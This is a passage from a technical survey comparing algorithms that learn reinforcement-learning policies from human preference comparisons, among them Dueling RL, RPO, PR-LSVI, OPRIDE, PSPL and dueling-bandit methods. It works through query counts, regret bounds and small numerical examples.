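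This bound has the same form as the one for comparisons, with a dimension-like factor times the logarithm of the number of policies. The main difference is that it has no $\kappa$. Apart from noise, a numerical reward of 30 is as informative as a reward of 3, so the bound depends only on the square of the reward size, whereas the bound for comparisons depends on it exponentially. Dragazis and colleagues also prove that $\rho^*$ is never more than $d$ and can be much smaller. If all the policies behave alike, $\rho^*$ is at most 1 regardless of the number of features, because any policy provides data about all the others. Random variation helps here too, since even one policy tries different actions and so reveals several weights.

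### Comparisons that matter for the choice

In the noisy example, an optimal design uses a third of its questions to compare A and B, although neither is the best policy. A learner that used early answers to choose later questions could mostly compare C and A.

*Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for choosing how to deploy a language model. Each candidate is a combination of a system prompt, safety guardrails and sampling settings. In each round, the model answers a user's request under two candidates, and a person or another model picks the better response. The experiment stops once the comparisons identify the best candidate with an error probability of at most $\delta$.

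The paper proves that any method with this guarantee needs, on average, at least about $\mathcal T^*\log(1/\delta)$ comparisons when $\delta$ is small. The constant $\mathcal T^*$ depends on how hard it is to tell the true situation from the most similar one in which a different candidate is best. Near-ties, such as C and A, therefore require many comparisons whatever the method. The paper's method matches this lower bound as $\delta$ approaches zero. It estimates the ideal shares from the answers so far and chooses later queries to bring the actual shares closer to them.

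Hu and colleagues separately consider answers that follow a preference model, where comparing some candidates gives information about others. Several sets of shares can then be equally good, so an adaptive learner might keep switching between them. They add a small penalty on the squared shares so that only one solution is best.

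## Adapting the queries while the policy is being learned

A learner that updates its estimates after each answer can stop asking about policies that no longer have a chance of being best. In the four-policy example, a few dozen answers may rule out B, and any later comparison with B wastes the person's time. But the learner must choose which policies to run next after each answer, and in a large environment this choice can be very slow to compute.

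### Keeping the policies that could still be best

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, keep a set of policies that could still be optimal and compare the two members whose difference in value is most uncertain. In each round $t$, the learner fits weights $\hat w_t$ by maximum likelihood and adjusts them if they exceed a known limit on their length. A policy $\pi$ stays in the set if, for every rival $\pi'$,

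$$\langle \hat w_t,\, \phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\rangle + b_t\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The first term is the policy's estimated lead over the rival, which is negative if the policy is behind. The second is a margin for error, which is wide in directions that the design matrix $\Sigma_t$ covers poorly. The learner therefore drops a policy only when a rival's estimated lead over it exceeds the margin. From the policies that remain, it picks the pair with the largest norm, as REGIME does, runs each policy once and asks the person which run is better.

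Suppose that, for the less decisive person with weights $(0.3, 0.2)$, the learner has already eliminated D and its estimated weights are correct. Let $b_t = 4$, which is about two standard errors for this person. After $N$ queries split equally among the three remaining pairs, every direction has a squared norm of $2/N$. B trails C by 0.8, so it drops out when $4\sqrt{2/N}$ falls below 0.8, after about 50 queries. The learner then compares only A and C. A trails C by 0.2 and drops out after about 375 more queries, for a total of 425. A learner that kept rotating through all three pairs would need 800 queries and have a regret of about 267, compared with 54 for the learner that dropped B.

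A margin of two standard errors would not be enough for a guarantee, because the learner checks the set after every answer and its queries depend on earlier noise. Pacchiano and colleagues use a far wider margin. One part of it is $20LW\sqrt{d\log(T(1+2T)/\delta)}$, where $L$ and $W$ bound the lengths of the feature totals and the weights. In the example, with a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, this part alone is nearly 500, so B would stay in the set for more than 700,000 queries. The theory is useful for showing how regret grows, but not for predicting when a policy will drop out.

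The rule limits regret because the best policy almost certainly stays in the set. A policy in the set can be behind the best one by at most the margin according to the estimate, and the estimate can be wrong by another margin. The learner also chose the pair with the largest norm, so each of the two policies it runs loses at most $2b_t\|x_t\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$, where $x_t$ is the query direction. As with REGIME, the squared norms sum to about $d$ times a logarithm, so the norms themselves sum to at most about $\sqrt{dT}$. Since $b_t$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, the total regret when the transition probabilities are known is at most

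$$R(T) = \tilde O\big(\kappa\, d\sqrt T\big).$$

The numbers of states and actions don't appear in this bound. The version in the abstract has an extra factor of $S$, but this seems to be a leftover symbol for the limit on the weights, which other formulas in the paper also write as $S$.

The method also allows features of a whole trajectory that aren't sums over steps, such as whether a journey crossed the same bridge twice. The best action may then depend on what happened earlier in the episode, so the candidates have to include policies with memory.

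### Counting answers in an unknown environment

If the transition probabilities are unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues estimate them from the same runs that they show to the person. The margin has to cover errors in this estimate too, and the regret bound becomes

$$\tilde O\Big(\kappa d\sqrt T + H^2\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|dT} + H^{3/2}|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|dT}\Big).$$

We can turn this into a number of answers. If the learner returns a policy picked at random from those it ran, its average loss is the regret divided by $T$. To bring this below $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

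$$\frac{\kappa^2d^2 + H^4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|d + H^3|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. The person answers a question in every round, so they keep answering while the learner explores the environment.

REGIME separates collecting exploratory runs from collecting human answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give its sample complexity as $(|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|d + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$, where the first term counts exploratory runs and only the second counts human answers. With 100 states, four actions, five features and $\kappa = 22$, the first term is about 17 times as large as the second.

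When the environment is known, the conversion from regret gives Dueling RL the same leading order as REGIME, $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, so adapting the queries doesn't reduce the number of answers in the worst case. It does reduce regret, and it helps when some policies are easy to rule out, as in the example.

### Sampling weights to avoid the search

Finding the most uncertain pair is intractable when the candidates are all the policies of an MDP. Dueling RL has this problem twice over, since it also has to work out which policies are still in the set. The randomised preference optimisation (RPO) of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replaces both searches with random sampling. Each round has four steps:

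1. The learner fits weights $\hat w_t$ to all the answers so far.
2. It draws random weights from a normal distribution centred on $\hat w_t$ with covariance $\beta_t^2\Sigma_t^{-1}$, where $\beta_t$ sets how widely the samples vary.
3. It finds a policy that is close to the best for the sampled weights.
4. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each, and the person compares the two runs.

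The samples vary most in the directions that the queries have covered least. Suppose the learner has made ten queries, all comparing A with B, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta_t = 1$. The standard deviation is then 0.04 along the direction $(1,-1)$, which those queries measured, and 1 along the unmeasured direction $(1,1)$. With an estimate of $(0.3, 0.2)$, one sample might be $(1.0, 0.9)$, which makes C the best policy, and the next $(-0.4, -0.5)$, which makes A the best. The learner then compares A with C, which covers the missing direction without a search for a pair that does so.

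A full search would find the weights and policy with the largest plausible lead over the comparison policy. According to the proof, a random sample does at least as well with probability at least $1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})$, or about one round in twelve. This is often enough to increase the regret by only a constant factor. However, the samples have to spread more widely than the learner's uncertainty about the weights, which adds a factor of $\sqrt d$. The regret is at most

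$$R(T) = O\Big(\sqrt{\kappa d^3T\log^3(dT/\delta)}\Big).$$

With $\kappa = 22$ and $d = 5$, the factor multiplying $\sqrt T$ is about 52 in RPO's bound and 110 in Dueling RL's. RPO's bound is lower whenever $d < \kappa$ because it uses a tighter bound on the estimated weights, not because of its sampling.

A second version of RPO aims only for a good final policy. It centres the samples on zero and ignores the current estimate when choosing which policies to run. At the end, it averages the estimated weights from all the rounds and returns a near-optimal policy for that average. It needs on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Its regret can grow in proportion to $T$, because many of the policies it tries are bad for this person.

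RPO's guarantees assume an oracle, a reinforcement learning method that takes any weights and returns a near-optimal policy for them, with high probability and in polynomial time. Such methods exist for problems with few states and actions, and for linear MDPs. In larger problems, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use standard deep reinforcement learning, which works well in practice but may not meet the assumption. The oracle's training runs don't count towards $T$, so a few rounds can still involve a lot of simulation. A short list of candidate policies with known value vectors needs no such training.

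### Collecting pairs and asking in batches

RPO makes the person wait while the learner trains a new policy for each question. Some of the questions are also useless, because if two samples in a row favour C, the person compares C with itself.

The batched version collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them, comparing each sampled policy with the best policy for the current estimate. Once the answers to these pairs would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by more than a chosen factor $g$, the learner selects questions from the pool. It repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the log-determinant, until the determinant is as large as if it had asked about every pair in the pool once. It can pick the same pair more than once. The person can answer the batch in any order, or several people with the same preferences can split it.

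Suppose the learner has asked once about each of A–B, A–C and B–C, so the determinant is 545, and $g = 2$. C is the best policy under the current estimate. Over the next ten rounds, the learner samples C eight times and A and B once each. The A–C pair would raise the determinant to 853, and the B–C pair would then raise it to 1,305, more than double the starting value. The eight C–C pairs add nothing. The learner asks two questions in these ten rounds, while RPO would have asked ten.

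The regret bound rises only by a factor of about $\sqrt g$. If no feature total is longer than $R$, the number of batches is at most

$$\frac{d}{\log g}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{TR^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

With $d = 5$, $g = 2$, $\lambda = 2$ and $R = 1$, a thousand rounds take at most 33 batches, but the person is not guaranteed to answer fewer questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that any method with regret of order $\sqrt T$ needs on the order of $T$ answers in the worst case, so any saving in questions depends on how many pairs are redundant.

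They tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The program generated the answers from the task's built-in reward. Training lasted 30 rounds with five pairs of trajectories per round, so plain RPO used at most 150 answers. They compared RPO, a batched version that asked about every pair, a batched version that selected questions, and ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Over ten repetitions, all three preference methods came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that selected questions needed the fewest answers and reached the highest reward of the three.

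Ordinary reinforcement learning queried the true reward about 4.9 million times in the same task. The preference methods also trained on millions of simulated steps, using a reward they had learned, so their lower query count doesn't mean preferences are tens of thousands of times more efficient. The test covered one simple task and included no rival preference method, so it doesn't show how RPO compares with Dueling RL or REGIME in practice.

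### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A learner can also see the two trajectories before deciding whether to ask which one the person prefers. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* does this for linear MDPs with the PR-LSVI algorithm. Like RPO, PR-LSVI samples reward weights and compares the new policy with the previous one. It also adds random noise to its estimates of future value, so the learner explores the environment as well as the person's preferences. This removes the need for an oracle, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

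Before asking, the learner draws two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, from its current distribution and measures how much they disagree about the pair. It asks only if the average disagreement is above a threshold $c$:

$$\mathbb E\,\big|\langle w-w',\; \phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\rangle\big| > c .$$

For a normal distribution with covariance $s^2\Sigma^{-1}$, this average is $2s/\sqrt\pi$ times the norm of the query direction under $\Sigma^{-1}$. The rule therefore uses the same measure of uncertainty as REGIME, but only to decide whether to accept a pair, which is far easier than searching for the best pair.

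The regret is of order $cT\sqrt d$, plus terms that grow no faster than $\sqrt T$. The number of answers is at most of order $d^4(\kappa+W^2)^2/c^2$, which doesn't grow with $T$ if $c$ is fixed. Setting $c = T^{-1/4}$ gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and up to order $\sqrt T$ answers, while $c = T^{-1/2}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$ and up to order $T$ answers. For 10,000 rounds, if we ignore all other factors, the first setting gives 1,000 units of regret with 100 answers, and the second gives 100 units with 10,000 answers.

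The bound on the number of answers seems loose. Each question has a squared norm of at least about $c^2/s^2$, and the squared norms of all the questions sum to about $d$ times a logarithm, so there can be at most about $ds^2/c^2$ questions. The algorithm sets $s^2$ to about $d(\kappa+W^2)$, which gives $d^2(\kappa+W^2)/c^2$. Reducing the average regret to $\varepsilon$ requires $c$ to be about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, so the count becomes $d^3(\kappa+W^2)/\varepsilon^2$. This matches RPO's count when $\kappa$ is much larger than $W^2$.

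### Comparing everything with one reference trajectory

The methods so far build new learning algorithms around preferences. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) instead converts preferences into numerical rewards and feeds them to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The learner runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory $\tau_0$ as a reference. It also keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far.

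When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory $\tau$, the learner checks how much the reward functions in the set disagree about the difference in value between $\tau$ and the reference trajectory $\tau_0$. If they nearly agree, it uses one of their values without asking the person. Otherwise, the person compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, and the learner converts the share that $\tau$ wins into a value difference by taking the log-odds. If $\tau$ wins 69% of the comparisons, the log-odds are 0.8, so the learner reports a reward of 0.8. It then discards the reward functions that fit this number badly. The learner always gives $\tau_0$ a reward of zero, which only shifts every return by the same amount.

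If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more runs in the environment than it would with the true rewards. With linear rewards and comparisons of whole trajectories, it needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$ answers to preference queries. This number depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how much error the algorithm tolerates, but not directly on the number of runs.

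The number of answers can still be far larger than the number of runs. If every state-action pair has its own reward and the person compares these pairs directly, the bound on answers is $\kappa^2H^2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the bound on runs is $H^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, the bound on answers is at least 320 times the bound on runs. A reward with a few features avoids most of these extra answers.

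A fixed reference is also inefficient for telling two good policies apart. For example, the reference might be a run of B when the learner has to determine whether C is better than A. For the person with weights $(0.3, 0.2)$, comparing A and C each with B takes about 4.5 times as many answers as comparing them directly. For the person with weights $(3, 2)$, it takes about 700 times as many, because both beat B almost every time and the learner has to distinguish a 99.97% win rate from a 99.75% win rate. Fitting one set of weights to all the answers would reduce the number of extra answers needed, but a comparison policy that improves during learning, as in RPO, avoids much of the problem.

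To convert shares to rewards, the learner must also know how the probability of each answer depends on the value difference. Wang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, identifying the best policy can be impossible even when there are only two possibilities.

### Choosing questions from an existing dataset

In some settings the learner can't run new policies but has a dataset of recorded trajectories. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use such a dataset both to learn how the environment behaves and to find questions. The version they analyse keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each one, it adds to the candidate set the best policy according to a pessimistic value estimate, which is the lowest value consistent with the data. Results that the dataset doesn't support therefore don't raise a policy's estimated value.

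The learner then looks for a pair of candidates and a pair of plausible reward functions where the two functions differ most about how much better one candidate is than the other. If one function rates C above A by 2 and another rates A above C by 3, they differ by 5. If both rate C above A, one by 8 and the other by 9, they differ by only 1, even if they give C itself very different values. The learner runs the two chosen candidates and asks the person to compare the resulting trajectories.

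After $K$ answers and with $N$ recorded trajectories, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,d_{\text{E}}\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $|\mathcal Q|$ and $|\Delta\mathcal R|$ are the sizes of the classes of value functions and reward differences, and $d_{\text E}$ measures how many answers it can take to pin down the reward. For linear rewards, $d_{\text E}$ and $\log|\Delta\mathcal R|$ are both about $d$, so the second term falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $\kappa d^2/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2)$ answers. The first term depends only on the dataset. Its coefficient $C^\dagger$ is large when the recorded trajectories miss situations that matter for judging good policies, and no number of answers can make up for that.

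Yang and colleagues tested a different program from the one they analysed. The tested program trains several neural networks as reward functions, computes values for each, and picks the two recorded trajectories on which they disagree most. It also plans less far ahead where its value estimates vary a lot, to avoid relying on errors in the learned reward. The table shows scores after ten questions per task, averaged over five repetitions.

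| Method | Ten robot-arm tasks | Six maze tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |
| Information-directed reward learning | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| Preference Transformer with pessimistic rewards | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| Questions on which reward models disagree | 30.4 | 27.1 |

OPRIDE's ten robot-arm scores average 67.3, not 65.3. On a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scored 79.0, compared with 13.8 when the same program picked questions at random and 9.7 when it picked them by disagreement about the reward. On a button-pressing task, random questions did just as well.

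Part of the performance comes from the dataset rather than the preference answers. On a task where the arm pushes an object, a learner trained with zero reward at every step scored 57.5. OPRIDE scored 59.1, and the other four methods scored between 1.8 and 30.7, so their learned rewards were worse than zero rewards. The ten questions helped much more on a sweeping task, where the score rose from 29.0 with zero rewards to 78.5 with OPRIDE.

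### Combining old answers with new ones

A learner may also have a set of old answers and the chance to ask more. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPL, a method that uses the old answers to form a first estimate, then explores. PSPL assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that is linear in known features. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and another over the transition probabilities. In each episode, it draws two samples of the weights and transition probabilities, finds the best policy for each sample, and asks the person to compare one run of each policy. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable weights and transitions.

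PSPL also models how reliable the person is, using two parameters. $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose the option they think is better, and $\lambda_r$ measures how well they know the true reward. The person answers according to their own reward weights, which differ from the true ones by normal noise with standard deviation $1/\lambda_r$. The learner needs to know both parameters, at least roughly.

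After $K$ new episodes, the loss of the returned policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3}{K}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta_2$ falls exponentially with the number of old answers. If the person never picks the worse trajectory, 100 old answers reduce the bound by a factor of about 270,000, however many states there are. A hundred pairs of trajectories can't cover a large environment, so this part of the guarantee looks too optimistic.

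The bound also goes to zero as $K$ grows, even if the person is wrong about the reward, which is hard to reconcile with the model of the person. If the true weights are $(0.3, 0.2)$ and $\lambda_r = 20$, about 19% of people would have weights that make A better than C. If the learner asks one of these people, all their answers, old and new, favour A, and more questions only make the learner more certain of the wrong policy. The guarantee makes sense only if the person's weights are accurate enough to rank the best policy first.

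Drawing exact samples from the two distributions is difficult, so the tests used an approximation. The program repeatedly refits its estimates to a random selection of the answers, with extra random noise, and treats each fit as a sample. Agnihotri and colleagues compared PSPL with the algorithm from Dueling RL and with Dueling Posterior Sampling, an earlier method that also samples its guesses. PSPL had lower regret on two small control tasks, and its regret fell further when the simulated person was more reliable or had given more old answers. But PSPL started with 1,000 old answers in this comparison and the Dueling RL algorithm started with none, so some of the difference comes from the extra data.

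They also tested image generation on a public dataset of over 500,000 human preferences, treating the steps that turn noise into an image as a trajectory. PSPL produced images with higher estimated reward than Dueling Posterior Sampling. They left out the Dueling RL algorithm because its search grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### The methods side by side

The table gives, to leading order, how many human answers are needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$, without logarithms or factors of the horizon. For Dueling RL, the batched version of RPO and PR-LSVI, the counts come from converting regret into the average loss of a policy picked at random from those the learner ran. The papers scale features and rewards differently, so small differences between the counts mean little. Shao and colleagues' method has no $\varepsilon$, because the person's threshold $\eta$ limits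 its accuracy.

| Method | Answer model | Environment | Human answers | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value ratios (Shao and colleagues) | Exact above a threshold $\eta$ | Known | $k\log(k/\eta)$ | At most $k^2$ planning problems, plus one for the final policy |
| REGIME (Zhan and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry | Unknown; explored before any questions | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Pair search, easy only for a short list |
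| Dueling RL | Bradley–Terry | Known | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Pair search within a shrinking set |
| Dueling RL | Bradley–Terry | Unknown | $(\kappa^2d^2+\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert d)/\varepsilon^2$ | Pair search within a shrinking set |
| RPO | Bradley–Terry | Any that the oracle can handle | $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | One reinforcement learning problem per round |
| RPO in batches | Bradley–Terry | Any that the oracle can handle | At most $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | As for RPO, plus greedy selection of questions |
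| PR-LSVI | Known link between value and probability | Unknown linear MDP | $d^5(\kappa+W^2)^2/\varepsilon^2$ as stated; $d^3(\kappa+W^2)/\varepsilon^2$ by the tighter count | Polynomial time |
| Fixed reference trajectory | Known link between value and probability | Depends on the algorithm used | $\kappa^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | One existing algorithm, plus a set of reward functions |
| OPRIDE | Bradley–Terry | Unknown; recorded data | $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$, plus an error that depends on the data | Hard search in theory; several neural networks in practice |
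| PSPL | Bradley–Terry with an imperfect rater | Unknown, with finitely many states | $\delta_2\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ new answers, plus the old ones | Two planning problems per episode, with approximate sampling |

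## Dueling bandits: treating each policy as a separate option

A dueling bandit treats each policy as a separate option, called an arm, and learns about an arm only from comparisons that include it. It therefore doesn't use the information that, with linear reward, a comparison of two policies gives about all the others. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

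*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives the standard definition of dueling bandits. In each round, the learner picks two of $K$ arms, which here are the policies, and sees which one wins. Arm $i$ beats arm $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$, and $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$. In the most general version, an adversary can change these probabilities every round. Even if they stay fixed, each pair has its own unknown probability, so there are 6 for four policies and about 50 million for 10,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model with linear reward, $d$ weights determine all of them.

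In return, the learner doesn't have to know the features, compute value vectors or model the environment, as long as it can run the policies and show the person the results.

### The cost of separate arms

Suppose the person always answers without error. Every policy except the best has to lose at least one comparison, since a policy that has never lost might still be the best. Each comparison has one loser, so the learner needs at least $|\Pi|-1$ comparisons. That many are enough if the learner compares the current winner with each remaining policy in turn.

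In the four-policy example, A beats B, C beats A, and C beats D, so the learner returns C after three questions. Ratio estimation took nine, one to choose the benchmark and eight for the binary search. Direct comparison is also more accurate here. If the person has an indifference threshold $\eta$, the final winner is within $\eta$ of the best policy, by the same argument that Shao and colleagues use for the benchmark, and there are no ratio estimates whose errors could widen this gap.

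With noisy answers, the learner has to repeat its questions. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, study a person who adds random noise to each option's true value and picks the option with the highest total. One kind of noise gives the Bradley–Terry model. They find an $\varepsilon$-optimal arm with probability $1-\delta$ using on the order of

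$$\frac{|\Pi|}{c^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairwise comparisons, where $c$ depends on the noise but not on the number of arms. They also prove that no method can do much better when the arms share no structure. Showing the person more than two options at a time doesn't reduce the order of the count if the person only names a winner.

The table compares these counts with those of linear methods when there are five features. In the exact case, the person notices differences of 1% of the benchmark's value. In the noisy case, no two policies differ in value by more than 1, and the goal is to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the best with 99% probability.

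| Candidates | Exact, direct | Exact, value ratios | Noisy, direct | Noisy, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | At most 37 | 6,500 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 99 | At most 48 | 214,000 | 35,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | At most 48 | 21.6 million | 38,000 |

The noisy direct figures assume 2,165 repetitions for each rival, enough to distinguish, with 99% probability, two policies that differ by 0.1. This favors direct comparison because it ignores the mistakes that can accumulate over many tests. The noisy linear figures use a fixed optimal design, the normal approximation and $\kappa = 5.1$, and take the smaller of the bounds with and without $\log|\Pi|$. Four policies differ in at most three directions, which lowers the figures in the first row.

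On these assumptions, the linear method starts to need fewer queries than the dueling-bandit method at about 50 candidates with exact answers and at about 13 with noisy ones. The figure of 13 is sensitive to $\kappa$. If values can differ by up to 3, $\kappa$ is 22 and the linear method needs about 52,000 queries for four policies and 167,000 for 10,000. With a long list of candidates, it still needs fewer queries by a factor of more than a hundred. With a short list, the learner can run a tournament and then fit weights to the answers, so it doesn't have to choose between the two methods.

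### Finding the winner and behaving well

Much of the work on dueling bandits assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. The arms need not have values, and the remaining arms can beat one another in a cycle.

Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, ask whether one method can both identify this winner and keep regret low. These goals conflict in an ordinary bandit because the learner tries one arm at a time, so it can't test an uncertain arm while using a good one. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms each round and can pair the best arm found so far with one it is still testing. Wang and Ding therefore distinguish two kinds of regret. Weak regret counts a round as a loss only if neither arm is the winner, while strong regret counts it as a loss unless both arms are the winner.

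Wang and Ding's method starts from any arm and works through the rest in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each group holds a knockout tournament, and its champion meets the current favourite. With eight arms, this takes seven pairwise tests. Each test repeats its question until the share of wins is clearly above or below one half. Dividing the allowed error equally among the groups would make the total number of questions grow like $N\log\log N$ for $N$ arms. The method instead gives larger groups a larger share, which keeps the total proportional to $N$. Only the tests that involve the true winner have to be right, so cycles among the other arms don't stop the method from finding it.

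If $\Delta$ is the smallest distance of any pair's win probability from 1/2, the method identifies the winner after an expected number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{N}{\Delta^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + \log\frac1\Delta\Big).$$

When every pair has the same gap, any method needs at least on the order of $N\Delta^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$ comparisons to identify the winner. If the learner then keeps testing challengers against the winner, its total weak regret stays of order $N$ for a fixed $\Delta$, however long it runs. To keep strong regret low, it must instead compare the winner mostly with itself, and its total strong regret grows like $N\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

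The dependence on $\Delta$ seriously limits the method when there are many policies. If 10,000 policies have values within 1 of each other, some two of them differ by at most about 0.0001, so $\Delta$ is at most about 0.000025 and $1/\Delta^2$ is at least about 1.6 billion. The method could have to test these two policies against each other even if both are bad. Wang and Ding can replace $\Delta$ with the winner's own smallest gap if the learner knows a lower bound on that gap. A designer who would accept any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can instead use the guarantee of Saha and Gopalan.

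A learner can also exploit large gaps between losing arms. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) point out that comparisons without the winner can be the most informative. Suppose the winner beats arm X only 51% of the time, while arm Y beats X 90% of the time. Losing to either arm rules X out as the Condorcet winner. Establishing such a loss with 99% reliability takes about 13,500 comparisons with the winner, but only five with Y. The learner first has to discover that Y is the right opponent, however, and the bound of Saad and colleagues reflects the comparisons needed both to find that opponent and to confirm the loss.

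This trick doesn't help when people compare policies by linear value under Bradley–Terry noise. The best policy is then the opponent most likely to beat X, so no other opponent is more useful for ruling X out.

### Sharing information across arms

In a linear dueling bandit, each arm has a known feature vector, and the probability that one arm beats another depends on the difference between their linear values. The previous two sections use this setting but add an environment. Despite its name, Dueling RL belongs with these linear methods rather than with those that treat each policy as a separate option.

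Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, trace the earlier bounds for this setting, which are of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ whether the learner picks both arms from a set of plausible winners or picks a leader first and then a challenger. The number of arms doesn't appear, but $\kappa$ does, and if rewards range from −5 to 5 it exceeds 22,000. Their own algorithm, GINOP, chooses both arms in one step. It picks the pair that maximises

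$$\hat f(x) + \hat f(x') + \omega(x,x'),$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated reward and $\omega(x,x')$ is how much the reward functions that fit the answers disagree about the difference between the two arms.

For the less decisive person with weights $(0.3, 0.2)$, suppose the estimates are already correct. Comparing C with itself scores $3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0$, with no uncertainty. Comparing A with C scores 5.8 plus the uncertainty for that pair, so the learner makes this comparison only while the uncertainty is above 0.2. It stops comparing B with C much earlier, once that pair's uncertainty falls below 0.8.

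The leading term of GINOP's regret bound doesn't grow with $\kappa$, but a second term does, as with the saturation-insensitive method of Zhang and colleagues. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct rewards, but this is true only of the leading term.

Contextual dueling bandits share information between policies without needing features for them. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a traveller's destination, and compares two actions. A policy maps contexts to actions, so one answer is evidence about every policy that would have chosen either action in that context. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) presents three algorithms. One of them runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other (*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, 2018). The computation it needs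 grows linearly with the number of policies, so Dudík and colleagues also look for ways to avoid handling each policy separately. However, contexts don't depend on earlier actions, so the model leaves out the main difficulty of planning in an MDP.

### Can linearity help without mixtures?

The value-ratio method needs few questions partly because the person compares mixtures that aren't on the list. Shao and colleagues suggest that linear reward alone wouldn't be enough to keep the number of questions small. They cite a lower bound, which they attribute to *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017), under which the number of comparisons within a fixed set must grow linearly with the set's size, even when values are linear.

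In the theorem of Kane and colleagues, the learner has to determine which of $n$ points a person likes and which they dislike, where a flat boundary separates the two groups. It can ask whether the person likes one point, or which of two points they like more. On the order of $\log n$ questions are enough in two dimensions, but some sets of points in three dimensions require a number proportional to $n$. For those sets, comparisons are useless and the learner has to ask about the points one by one. A preference learner only has to find the best point, so the theorem doesn't directly give the bound that Shao and colleagues need.

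Their claim is correct all the same, and three nonnegative features are enough to show it.

| Policy | Value vector | Weights of someone who likes it best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 40, 20) |
| 2 | (8, 0.1, 0.99) | (1, 200, 1,000) |
| 3 | (12, 0.01, 0.9999) | (1, 800, 40,000) |
| 4 | (14, 0.001, 0.999999) | (1, 4,000, 2,000,000) |
| 5 | (15, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

The fifth person ranks the policies 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each of the others moves a different policy to the top and leaves the rest in the same order. The first person, for example, values the five policies at 40, 31.8, 32.4, 34.0 and 35. If the fifth person is answering, the learner can't rule out policy 2 until it loses a comparison, because the second person would have given the same answers up to then. The same is true of policies 1, 3 and 4, so the learner needs four comparisons for five policies. This construction works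 for any number of policies, so linearity alone can't reduce the worst case below $|\Pi|-1$ comparisons.

Mixtures avoid this because they let the learner split the space of weights anywhere, whereas comparing two policies on the list splits it at a fixed boundary. Here, each of those fixed boundaries separates at most two of the five people from the rest. With mixtures, the learner can ask whether the third weight is more than 5,000 times the first. The answer is yes for the third and fourth people and no for the others. Two more such questions identify any of the five, and a list twice as long needs only one more, provided the person can tell such similar mixtures apart.

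Fixed lists are also rarely this bad. With two features and nonnegative weights, the learner can sort the corners of the hull from most of the first feature to most of the second. Comparing two neighbours shows which side the best corner is on, so ten questions are enough to find it among a thousand.

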